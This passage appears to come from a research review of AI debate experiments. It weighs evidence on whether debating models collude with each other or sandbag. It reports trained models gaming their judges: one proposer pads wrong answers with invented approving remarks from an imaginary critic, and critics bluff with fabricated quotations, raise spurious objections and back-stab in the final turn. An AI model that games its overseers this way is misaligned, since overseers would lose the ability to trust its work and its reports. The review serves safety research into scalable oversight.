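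The gap between the sides is smaller than the two raters' typical disagreement about a single argument. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the gap has a harmless cause, because a story can be misread in many ways and a rater will therefore more often think of a different false argument than of a different true one. Still, their method is the most useful in this group of studies for detecting a lack of effort, because it doesn't depend on the verdict. It would be worth repeating with model debaters.

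### Courtesy, concessions and refusals

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 engaged less with its opponents' arguments than human debaters did. Judges rated how well debaters responded to each other's arguments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (addressed everything), and GPT-4 averaged 1.6, compared with 2.5 for humans. GPT-4 also quoted about a third as much new material per round, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for humans.

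One pair of transcripts, chosen as an illustration, shows the difference. The question was why a Soviet spy in a story sold weapons to two Cuban agents. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats, and the false one was that he wanted to make trouble for the Americans. In the GPT-4 debate, both sides relied on the same line of dialogue. The debater with the correct answer began its reply by saying that it respected its opponent's interpretation. The opponent later hurt its own case by quoting the passage in which the spy plants evidence against the Cubans, but the other side did not use this against it. The judge called the debate circular and ended it 65% confident in the correct answer. In the human debate on the same question, the debater with the correct answer pointed out that the opponent's quotations came from before the spy betrayed the Cubans, and the judge finished 99% confident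 in the correct answer.

Ordinary politeness and poor reading explain the GPT-4 transcript at least as well as collusion does. GPT-4 had no evident reason to protect either answer, and both verdicts counted as correct.

Assigned sides prevent a debater from openly agreeing with its opponent, and the prompt for GPT-4 explicitly forbade it to concede its answer. The same prompt allowed it to give up smaller claims and ignore objections. It also told GPT-4 to take every chance to expose flaws in the opponent's argument, so staying silent about a flaw violated that instruction, though it was consistent with another.

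Human debaters sometimes conceded despite having an assigned side. In one debate about the specialties of two doctors in a story, a debater assigned the false answer first told the judge that neither answer was correct and quoted the lines that proved it. The debater then tried to guess what the question writer had been thinking. The judge chose the other answer, which the dataset marks as correct, so the debate was recorded as a success. The concession was honest, but the example shows that a debater can stop defending its assigned answer as literally true without the accuracy figure revealing it.

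GPT-4's concessions were less obvious. Judges learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story, or about the answer it was arguing against, because its replies often revealed when it was lying. When GPT-4 was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for a false answer and 74% of the time if it argued for a true one. Human consultants arguing for false answers fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 lies poorly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues likewise say that models trained on human feedback tend to argue badly for wrong answers.

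Khan and colleagues also found signs that this weakness could change. When they selected the most persuasive of several drafts, consultants improved more at defending false answers than true ones, but in debates the same selection favoured the true side. If reluctance to lie fully explained the true side's advantage, selection should have reduced that advantage in debates too. The presence of an opponent probably explains the difference, though selection can only choose among drafts that the model is willing to write.

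Refusing to argue at all would be the plainest form of holding back. Radhakrishnan looked for it before starting any training, and listed a model refusing to defend the incorrect answer among the main things to avoid. The preliminary tests gave broadly the hoped-for results, so refusals were evidently not common enough to stop the project, but the write-up gives no count. According to the write-up, earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents' arguments, so Radhakrishnan had the debaters write without seeing each other's speeches. This made the debates workable, but it also made it impossible to observe a debater passing over a flaw in its opponent's speech.

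### What the debaters stood to gain

A model has little at stake in a question about a science-fiction story, and no experimenter gave the debaters a shared aim, so they had no known motive to collude. The lack of clear evidence for collusion is therefore to be expected, even if the models would collude when given a reason.

Some of the human debaters' incentives would have rewarded collusion. In the two-round study, Parrish and colleagues paid writers $0.20 for each judge who chose the correct answer when they had argued for it, and $0.75 for each judge who chose the incorrect answer or abstained when they had argued for the incorrect one. They set the higher rate because a false answer is harder to defend, but it meant that the two sides' combined pay depended on the judge's choice. Suppose two writers took turns on each side, with one judge per debate. Over two debates, each would earn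 $0.20 if the judges always chose the correct answer, but $0.75 if the writer defending the correct answer deliberately lost each time.

Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 90% for the correct answer, the two debaters score −0.15 and −3.32. If the judge ends undecided, each scores −1. Two debaters who swapped sides after each debate would therefore total about −3.47 each over two debates if they competed and both debates ended at 90% for the correct answer, but −2 each if they agreed to leave the judge at 50%. The researchers ranked participants separately for true and false sides, so such a pact would have lowered its members' true-side rankings and raised their false-side rankings.

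There is no sign that anyone exploited either scheme. Parrish and colleagues' raters rated arguments for correct answers slightly higher, the opposite of what we would expect if writers were deliberately losing when assigned the correct answer. Michael and colleagues' judges gained more information per round from human debates than from any other format, so the debaters were not keeping them undecided.

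The GPT-4 debates come closer to what collusion would produce. Judges gained almost no information per round, and many of their estimates stayed between 50% and 60%. But GPT-4 had no score to maximise in these debates, and its repetitive quoting is enough to explain why judges learned so little. The same result would be suspicious if the debaters were skilled, but GPT-4 could barely argue, so it is very weak evidence of collusion.

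The trained debaters did have a constant-sum reward. Arnesen and colleagues had the model write two speeches for the same side of the same debate and favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side. Radhakrishnan rewarded each debater according to how much the judge preferred its answer to the opponent's, and at first added a separate score for general quality, which turned out to be unnecessary. For the reasons given earlier, both rewards should discourage debaters from going easy on their opponents, provided that the judge responds to criticism. Arnesen and colleagues' judge apparently didn't respond much, so the model had little incentive to improve its rebuttals, and quoting more was an easier way to win.

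Two of the groups raised the untested case of deceptive models. Radhakrishnan proposed testing next whether debate still works when the models are scheming against their overseers. Khan and colleagues cautioned that their models tended to be honest and that debate might not suit deceptive ones.

### Arguing against one's own belief

A model may argue worse for one side simply because it believes the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested models on subjective questions, where neither side has the advantage of being correct. The researchers measured which position each model held, then described to it a judge with conflicting views and let it choose a side to defend. Models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. The researchers also compared how well the models argued for and against what they believed.

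Models were more persuasive when they defended their own position. This can happen without a partner or a secret aim, so a model's weak performance on one side of a question is poor evidence of collusion. But when raters compared arguments in pairs, they judged the ones that went against the model's beliefs to be of higher quality. An experimenter looking for sandbagging would therefore have suspected opposite sides depending on whether they used the ratings or the verdicts. The experiment also found that the debater who spoke second had a significant advantage, so the first speaker could appear to be holding back only because of the speaking order.

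The reading experiments show a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret. Before training their debater on debates against itself, Arnesen and colleagues asked it which answer it would rather defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on those questions and in 65.7% on the rest, where the debater assigned the correct answer would have preferred the wrong one. Some of this difference must come from the questions, since one that misleads the debater is probably hard for everybody. Some may come from the debater putting less effort into defending an answer it would not have chosen. The gap was larger in double consultancy (82.2% against 62.0%), where the speakers never saw each other's speeches, so the effect doesn't depend on how debaters treat their opponents.

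Replacing a model's copy with an unrelated opponent of similar strength, as in the earlier planted-error test, can therefore reveal favouritism only if the model defends the same answer in the same speaking position both times. If it then argued worse against the copy, neither its beliefs nor the question's difficulty could explain the difference.

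## What happens when debaters are trained against each other

Radhakrishnan and Arnesen's group trained debaters to defend whichever answer the experimenters gave them. In 2026, two teams trained debaters without assigned sides. One player solves a problem and the other comments on the solution, which may well be correct. The critic is free to agree, so the experimenters can watch whether it keeps agreeing as training proceeds. A third team trained much smaller models on a more complicated game. Nobody asked these models to hold back, apart from one side experiment with prompts that told debaters to mislead.

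### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues used the most capable models of the three teams. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. Flash Lite solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that and soon passed it, so the judge was then grading a model that was better than it at these problems.

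The judge's eight votes set both debaters' rewards, and the team used the true answers only for measurement. For comparison, the team also trained one proposer on the judge's votes without a critic and another on the true answers. The proposer trained on the true answers gives a rough ceiling on performance.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
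|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the judge alone and the ceiling:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from few runs, and the four debate runs differed in their word limits or prompts. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

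After the peak, the reward of the proposer trained without a critic kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training. In one example, the proposer had to find the number of orders in which a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch. It answered 128 (the correct answer is 704) and padded its solution with comments from Bob, an imaginary critic who couldn't find any flaws. The judge accepted the answer. Over the course of training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

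When training included a real critic, these tricks did not become established, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Debate took longer to reach that accuracy, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

The two kinds of mistake a judge can make help to show which way a critic has drifted. A critic that goes easy leaves the judge accepting more wrong answers, while one that attacks unfairly leaves it rejecting more right ones. Across all solutions,

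share accepted − share correct = share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected

If two debaters had learned to be lenient with each other, the proposer's reward would have diverged from its accuracy, as it did in the runs without a critic. In the debate runs, the reward rose more moderately. The team also tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one. Growing leniency would have lowered it, but growing unfairness would have too.

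### The critic stops agreeing

The "Honest Broker" critic largely stopped conceding during training, although under its prompt truth came before winning and getting the proposer unfairly penalised counted as a failure. Under a second prompt, the critic had to give the strongest evidence against the solution and could not suggest it was right. After training, critics under both prompts behaved the same way, attacking and nitpicking.

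The reward explains why a critic would object to a correct solution. If the critic confirms the solution and all eight votes go to the proposer, the critic gets nothing. If it instead complains that the problem doesn't specify whether the numbers are real or complex, and one of the eight votes changes, it gets 0.125, so training reinforces the complaint. Kenton and colleagues' critic raised this kind of ambiguity, which sometimes won it a fraction of the votes but seldom a majority. Pointing out steps that the proposer had actually skipped or failed to justify worked better.

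The disappearance of concessions is good evidence that this reward removes a general habit of agreeing, whether the habit came from politeness or from earlier training in helpfulness. It is weaker evidence about leniency toward errors, because the reward penalises honest concessions as well as lenient ones. The paper doesn't count concessions or separate those made to correct solutions from those made to wrong ones. About a third of the proposer's earliest solutions were wrong, so the early critic may have let many errors pass, or it may have conceded mostly to correct solutions. By the end, about three-quarters of the solutions were right, so a critic that attacks nearly everything is directing roughly that share of its attacks at correct answers.

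A critic's win rate against the current proposer can't show whether the critic is improving, since the proposer improves too. The team therefore also matched each saved version of the proposer with slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. In roughly the first quarter of training, later critics were harder to beat than earlier ones. If the two roles had been learning to collude, later critics would have been easier to beat. After about 40% of training, neither side improved consistently, and the team saw no clear cycles of the kind Irving and colleagues had worried about. But the comparison would miss any weakness that the critic had from the start and never lost, since all the versions descend from one starting model.

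Preliminary runs in which debaters could draw, or in which a fixed model served as critic, did no better than runs without a critic. A draw is the most obvious way for two debaters to stop competing, but the paper doesn't report how the debaters used the option. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. Arcadia Alignment's sampling experiments, however, found that having a critic helped but optimising it added little.

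### A limit on words

These results depend on a word limit that the team added after its first attempts failed. In preliminary runs, the critic had no limit. Its critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in their post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team then limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words but left the critic's private reasoning unrestricted. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates, although accuracy remained stable.

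The team believes that current models and protocols will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless something restrains it. The critic attacked without encouragement, but it was difficult to keep its attacks honest enough to be useful.

One critique from late in training shows how well the limit can work. The problem is to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer finds a lower bound for one quantity, assumes that the quantity can reach it, and arrives at about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explains that at this bound a cubic equation has only one real root, while the proposer's argument requires three. The judge checks this at great length and correctly rules against the proposer, though it never finds the right answer itself.

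Other errors take more words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues worry that limiting the critic's length may also suppress substantive criticism, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. The limit also makes it harder to search these transcripts for withheld criticism. A critic with two objections and only 100 words has to cut something, and it will cut the objection that wins the fewest votes per word. If that objection is the more serious one, the transcript will look the same as if the critic had been sandbagging.

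### Bluffing a judge who can't check

In another experiment, the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The judge could hardly solve the problems on its own, so it had to rely on the debaters.

The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question, with capitals and bold type for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were nearly always about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, but it became more reliable when a third turn let the proposer answer the critique. With that turn, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In its rebuttals, the proposer also used capitals and made accusations.

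Bluffing works much less well on a judge who can check the claims. In one debate before the normal judge, the proposer correctly solves a problem about logarithms in geometric sequence. The critic claims to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", saying that the proposer contradicted itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge checks the algebra, finds no contradiction and rejects the claim. The quoted phrase comes from the critic's prompt, which told it to look for an error of exactly that kind but required the error to be real.

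In a tamer critique, from a debate before the weakened judge, the critic asserts no mistake and only asks the judge to look carefully at how the proposer differentiated a function. The solution was correct, and the more adversarial of the two prompts instructs a critic that can't find a flaw to do just this. A reader who didn't know the prompt or the right answer could easily have mistaken the critique for leniency.

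The weakened judge gave the critic little incentive to find real flaws, since an invented quotation could win the same votes. A critic might then stop looking for errors and miss many of them without colluding with its opponent.

### Agreeing first, attacking last

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on competition mathematics and saw the critic exploit the judge more and more. That experiment used Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B for both debaters. The judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in the first set of runs and Qwen3-30B in the second.

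The shorter version of the game had one solution and one critique. The longer version added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final reply by the critic. With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy after training in either version fell between that of a model trained only on the judge's verdict and that of a model trained on true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods gave similar results because this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start. These results come from a single random seed.

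The proposer improved even as the judges got worse. After about 50 training steps of the longer game, the Llama judge's verdicts began to agree with the truth much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also declined, but more slowly and less severely. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution as incomplete or short of the standard of a proof. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques.

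A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct work, because training compares solutions to the same problem with one another. If the judge accepts 10% of the correct solutions and 2% of the wrong ones (invented figures), the correct ones still receive more reward on average, and the proposer moves toward them. A harsh critic slows this process but doesn't reverse it, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

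In the longer game, the critic also learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its last turn. The team calls this a back-stab. Someone who read only the first critiques would have concluded that the critic became more lenient over training.

This isn't leniency, because the judge rules only after the critic's final reply. Agreeing in the first critique does not by itself hurt the critic's chances, and it leaves the proposer with no objection to rebut. When the objection does come, the proposer has no turn left. Suppose the critic wins 80% of debates if it attacks in both turns, 90% if it agrees and then attacks, and 20% if it agrees throughout. (These figures are invented too.) The critic that agrees throughout is going easy on the proposer, and it gives up reward by doing so. The back-stabbing critic, which agrees and then attacks, collects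 the most reward, and all of its gain comes from the proposer's losses. Collusion would require the proposer to gain something too, but the judge rejects its proposal.

The critic was trying to win, but whether its opening agreement helped is less certain. The final attack may have been so effective that the first critique made no difference, in which case the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged agreement in that critique. An experimenter could test this by keeping the final attack fixed, replacing the first critique with a hostile one, and asking the judge again.

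*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post that draws on competitive debating, mentions the same manoeuvre as a problem among human debaters, who call it sandbagging in the last speech. They mean saving an argument until the other side can't answer it, which is close to the opposite of underperforming. The post also observes that conceding makes no sense in this kind of game unless something rewards it, and the behaviour of both trained critics supports this.

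Wells and colleagues blame two features of their game. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, and it always speaks last. They suggest having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, which would remove the advantage of the back-stab. They also suggest heavily penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious. This penalty needs care, because a critic that has found a real but subtle flaw might keep quiet if it expects the proposer to convince the judge that the objection is spurious.

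Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems, and they think this led the other team to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. The limits on critiques probably matter at least as much, since DeepMind's own critic also overwhelmed the judge when it could write freely. The proposer also spoke last in DeepMind's three-turn game, which rules out a back-stab.

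### Two proposers with one answer

Both teams gave the debaters unequal roles, which guarantees some disagreement. Wells and colleagues had also considered a more symmetrical game, in which each debater offers a solution and the judge picks the better one. Without assigned positions, the debaters often produced essentially the same solution. They then agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued about superficial details.

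Agreement between the debaters looks more like collusion than anything else in these experiments, but it has a mundane explanation. Two copies of a competent model tend to solve a problem in the same way, and if that solution is right, they have nothing to dispute.

A designer should worry about the case where both copies make the same mistake, because neither then has an incentive to point it out. Suppose each offers the proof that divides by zero. The judge has to choose between two equivalent proofs, so each debater can expect a reward of about 0.5. A debater that points out the error in its opponent's line 23 exposes the same error in its own proof, so it still can't expect more than 0.5. The debaters would therefore stay silent about the error, even though their rewards add up to one and even if neither had any aim beyond winning. The proposer–critic game avoids this because the critic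 has no solution of its own to defend.

A second team ran into a related problem. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that its researchers abandoned debate between two proposers early on, after realising that debaters gain nothing by engaging with each other if the judge scores each one only on the quality of its final answer.

Assigning opposite sides restores the disagreement. The prompts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. That keeps a debate going, but unlike the DeepMind runs, such a setup can't show how often a critic agrees when it is free to, or how this changes with training.

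### A game the models did not learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested a different protocol, which theorists designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. A prover defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. An estimator, which has the critic's role, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it judges to be most wrong, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough to check. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test used in the earlier experiments.

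The abstract reports that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or collapse into equilibria in which the debate conveys no information. If that were so, the study would matter a good deal here, because successful collusion might look from outside like an equilibrium in which nobody reveals anything.

The training curves show that the models hardly learned. The main experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It ran for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover's weights only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in all. KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved from its starting point, stayed almost flat. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative. It would have been higher if the prover had learned to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou remark that a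 frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way.

The estimator did little better, with accuracy around 60% and no clear upward trend. Its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), fluctuated throughout training. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time always scores 0.25. A few scores of 0 in the untrained baseline came from cases where the estimator failed to give a valid probability, so they don't indicate perfect predictions.

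Results were similar with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the smaller claims have little to do with the claim they should support, and the estimator puts each of them near 50% even though it has the full story. The debate is arguably uninformative, but nothing in the study suggests that the players had reached an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its behaviour. They could have done much better but didn't learn how. The paper attributes the failures to structure rather than scale, yet lists model size and computing power first among its limitations. An explanation based on those limitations fits the curves better.

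Even if training had succeeded, the experiment would have provided little evidence about collusion. A stronger model acting as an oracle supplied the labels used to compute both players' training signals, so the debaters did not have to persuade a judge. The estimator was trained with supervised learning to match those labels, so it never faced the critic's choice between winning a debate and sparing its opponent. Guan and Hou also had no measure of hidden flaws, as they acknowledge.

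Exploration hacking could in principle also produce a flat curve, but only in a model able to do better. These models could barely form a sensible argument about the story, and that weakness, together with noisy rewards and roughly twenty updates, is enough to explain the flat curve.

### What constant attack can hide

Training clearly changed the critic in only two experiments. In both, the critic shifted from agreeing to attacking, and eventually its attacks became unfair. No one observed copies of a model becoming lenient toward each other, although they shared weights and were free to agree. This is evidence against the idea that self-play alone causes such leniency, and it is what the constant-sum reward should produce.

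But both teams started from favourable conditions. The DeepMind critic conceded often but not always at first, so its probability of speaking was far above the 0.001 in the earlier table. The results show that the reward removes a common habit of agreeing, but not how it affects a critic that almost never speaks on a subject.

Such a silence would also be hard to notice in a critic this combative. Suppose one problem in 500 is on a subject where the critic always lets false answers pass. If it openly concedes on all of those problems, its overall concession rate rises by at most 0.2 percentage points. If it objects to the notation instead, the rate doesn't rise at all. Wells and colleagues published complete debates on 20 randomly chosen problems, which is more than most teams do, but a sample of that size has only about a 4% chance of including even one problem on that subject.

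Bluffing makes sandbagging even harder to detect. A critic that always objects forcefully never seems to be holding back, so a reader who judges effort by tone will be misled. A better measure would take solutions with known errors and count how often the critique identifies the error in each subject. Neither team reports such a count. On competition mathematics, it would mostly measure skill anyway, since a model has no obvious reason to hide a mathematical error.

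## Do critics know of flaws they do not report?

A critic that misses an error has sandbagged only if it could have found and explained the error, so an experimenter needs to know what the critic could have done as well as what it did. Buhl and colleagues' safety case assumes an exploration guarantee, and they list six early ideas for obtaining one. Two of these need only extra sampling or training.

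### Two ways to estimate lost reward

For the first check, Buhl and colleagues propose best-of-n sampling, which means drawing many replies from a trusted model and keeping the best. A trusted model is one that developers have grounds to believe isn't holding back. The best reply's reward indicates how much a critic can gain from more search, and they treat it as a lower bound on the reward the model under test should be able to reach with more training.

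In the line 23 example, a critic earns 0.2 by staying silent and 0.7 by naming the error. If it names the error with probability q, the best of ten replies earns on average:

0.2 + 0.5 × [1 − (1 − q)¹⁰]

For a trusted model with q = 0.1, this comes to 0.53. A suspect critic with q = 0.001 scores about 0.20 from a single reply and only 0.205 from the best of ten. An experimenter who sampled only the suspect critic would conclude that it had almost no shortfall, but comparing it with the trusted model shows a shortfall of about 0.33.

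However, this only works if the trusted model can find the error. When it is weaker than the critic, as it often will be, it can't help with flaws that only the critic would notice. The highest-scoring reply may also be a bluff that earns the extra reward by misleading the judge.

The second check, described earlier, keeps training the critic against a frozen proposer. Buhl and colleagues present it as a test of the proposer, which probably wasn't exploration hacking if its reward holds up. But the reward could also hold up because the critic is holding back, so the test would be better with a trusted model in the critic's place. A fall in the reward needs checking too, because the critic may only have become better at fooling the judge.

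### Fifty critiques of every solution

Arcadia Alignment ran a test close to the first check, though its aim was to learn whether a stronger critic makes the proposer more accurate. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge.

1. Sonnet writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution, or 2,500 critiques in all.
2. The judge reads a solution with one critique and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The score J is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the total for "yes" and "no".
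3. A simulated critic draws m critiques of a solution at random and submits the one with the lowest J. Averaging J over the critiques it might submit gives the solution's value.
4. A simulated proposer draws n solutions and submits the one with the highest value. The researchers then calculate how often that solution is correct.

Nobody has to repeat the draws, because a formula gives the result. If r is a critique's rank among the 50, with 50 the most damaging, the critic submits it with probability:

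(r/50)ᵐ − ((r − 1)/50)ᵐ

With m = 1, each critique has a 2% chance. With m = 10, the most damaging critique has an 18% chance, and the five most damaging together have a 65% chance.

The experiment covered 28 questions (programming problems, formal proofs and grid puzzles) that Sonnet could solve sometimes but not reliably. Raising m from 1 to 10 made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three types. The result was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet solved some of the time.

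Suppose Sonnet usually had a decisive objection available but submitted a mild one nine times out of ten. A pool of 50 critiques would almost certainly contain the decisive objection, and the critic with m = 10 would often submit it. If this happened on many wrong solutions that the averages did not already expose, accuracy should have risen. The result is therefore some evidence that Sonnet did not commonly withhold decisive objections.

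This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the critic with m = 1 is already an average over all 50 critiques. For example, if five critiques of a wrong solution name the error and lower J to 0.3, while the other 45 leave it at 0.8, the solution's value with m = 1 is 0.75. A correct solution with a value of 0.78 already beats it, so the proposer gains nothing when m = 10 lowers the wrong solution's value to 0.47. Yet in an ordinary debate with one critique, the same critic would fail to name the error nine times out of ten.

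A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging over more critiques and rebuttals helped a great deal. Selecting the most adversarial ones added very little, except on programming problems when the debate included a rebuttal.

Proposer accuracy also does not measure the lost reward that Buhl and colleagues want to estimate. Submitting the most damaging critique lowers J by construction. If J falls equally for right and wrong solutions, the critic earns more but the proposer still submits the same solution, so accuracy does not change.

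Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the result conclusive, since the estimates become noisier as m rises. A stronger critic improved accuracy on five of the ten programming questions and reduced it on one. The difference usually depended on whether the critic could work out an input that made the program fail.

One of these questions concerns a random walk on a tree with several arms of equal length. The program uses a formula that the proposer guessed from a single sample. Two critiques test the formula on a tree with two arms of length one, where it gives six expected steps. The first also calculates six, finds no counterexample and leaves J at 0.59. The second calculates four, rejects the formula and lowers J to zero. The true value is five, so the second critique is right to reject the formula but has the wrong number. The reward gap of 0.59 is the kind of loss that repeated sampling can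 reveal, but the first critique missed the flaw because of an arithmetic error, not by deliberately withholding it.

The experiment provides little evidence about criticisms that the model almost never produces. If a criticism has a probability of q = 0.001 of appearing in each critique, there is a 95% chance that a pool of 50 critiques won't contain it. The prompts also forbade the critic to concede, which removed the simplest way to hold back criticism. Sonnet had no evident reason to protect a wrong answer to a programming puzzle.

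### Recognising an error and persuading the judge

In the DeepMind experiment, the critic's reward levelled off fairly early in training. To find out whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic, using the true answers. Critics learned to classify solutions well but were slow to learn to persuade the judge.

If the model had been hiding its ability to recognise errors, it should have done badly at classification too. Withheld effort could explain the results only if the critic revealed its knowledge when an answer checker set the reward and concealed it when the judge did. That is possible, but nothing in the experiment gives the critic a reason to do it. The obvious difference between the two tasks is that the reward set by the judge depends on changing the judge's mind.

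An invented example shows how much a stubborn judge can matter. Suppose the critic classifies 90% of solutions correctly and always reports its honest opinion. The judge alone is right 75% of the time, and when the two disagree, the critic changes the judge's mind in 30% of cases. If their errors are independent, the judge ends up right in this share of cases:

75% + (25% × 90% × 30%) − (75% × 10% × 30%) = 79.5%

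Even without withholding anything, the critic would score 90% on the first task but only 79.5% on the second. Learning to classify perfectly would raise its score on the second task by only three points, so training would have little to reinforce.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too stubborn or its votes too noisy. Persuading the judge may also be harder for the critic than classifying a solution. The critic can classify a solution by solving the problem and comparing final answers, without finding the faulty step, but to persuade the judge it usually has to explain where the solution went wrong. Even a judge that accepts the criticism may still need to work out the right answer itself, because it rules only on the final answer.

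The researchers didn't examine the transcripts of these runs in detail, and they warn that the two rewards are not directly comparable. They take the classification result as confirmation that the model had a latent ability, but some of that ability may have developed during the extra training. The result therefore doesn't establish that the critic in the main experiment recognised the errors it missed. Reading the second group of critiques would narrow the possibilities by showing whether the judge was at fault for ignoring critiques that named the faulty step.

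The comparison of saved critics and proposers described earlier is a rough version of Buhl and colleagues' second check. The critic improved during the first quarter of training, which shows that early critics were missing winning arguments that training could bring out.

The later plateau could mean that the critic had run out of good arguments, that the judge wouldn't accept more of them, or that the critic never tried certain ones. The team measured this plateau in steps of only 5% of the training run, and the later critics had also trained against a changing proposer. A full version of the check would hold the proposer fixed for much longer while the critic trained on the judge's votes. Neither of these DeepMind experiments did this.

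### Critics who could agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) ran debates without any training on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles, and let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

Judges and critics were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, and has a maximum of 1. In the Claude Opus runs, a judge that accepted every answer would be right about 61% of the time but score 0.38.

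| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge's score from the answer alone | Critic's score | Gain from debate, in points | Wrong answers the critic endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | +14.0 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | +15.7 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | +14.0 | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | +1.4 | 53% |
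| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.2 | 37% |

The gain is relative to consultancy, and one point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The critics' scores and the final column follow from the published counts of right and wrong endorsements. The judges' scores come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same team's post about the work.

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic classified answers clearly better than the judge. The changes in the last two were small and could be due to chance. Replacing the 35B judge in the third pairing with the 122B model cut the gain from 14.0 points to 3.3. This fits the explanation that debate helps when the critic is the better classifier, but simplifying the judge's prompt also halved the gain. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general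 capability.

They add a second condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16–31% with one. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero separately, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

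The last column of the table is more relevant to sandbagging. Critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers they saw, but we can't tell from the experiment how many of those they recognised as wrong. Elasky and colleagues measured a critic's ability by the position it took in the debate, so a critic that found an error and agreed anyway would count as a poor classifier. The column is therefore an upper limit on how often critics knowingly endorsed a wrong answer, and the true figure could be zero.

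Claude Opus reviewed the transcripts and judged that in 85–100% of the wrongful endorsements it reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that framing. This is some evidence about the causes, but Opus was the only reviewer and no human had checked its labels. A critic that was deliberately withholding flaws could also produce this kind of transcript.

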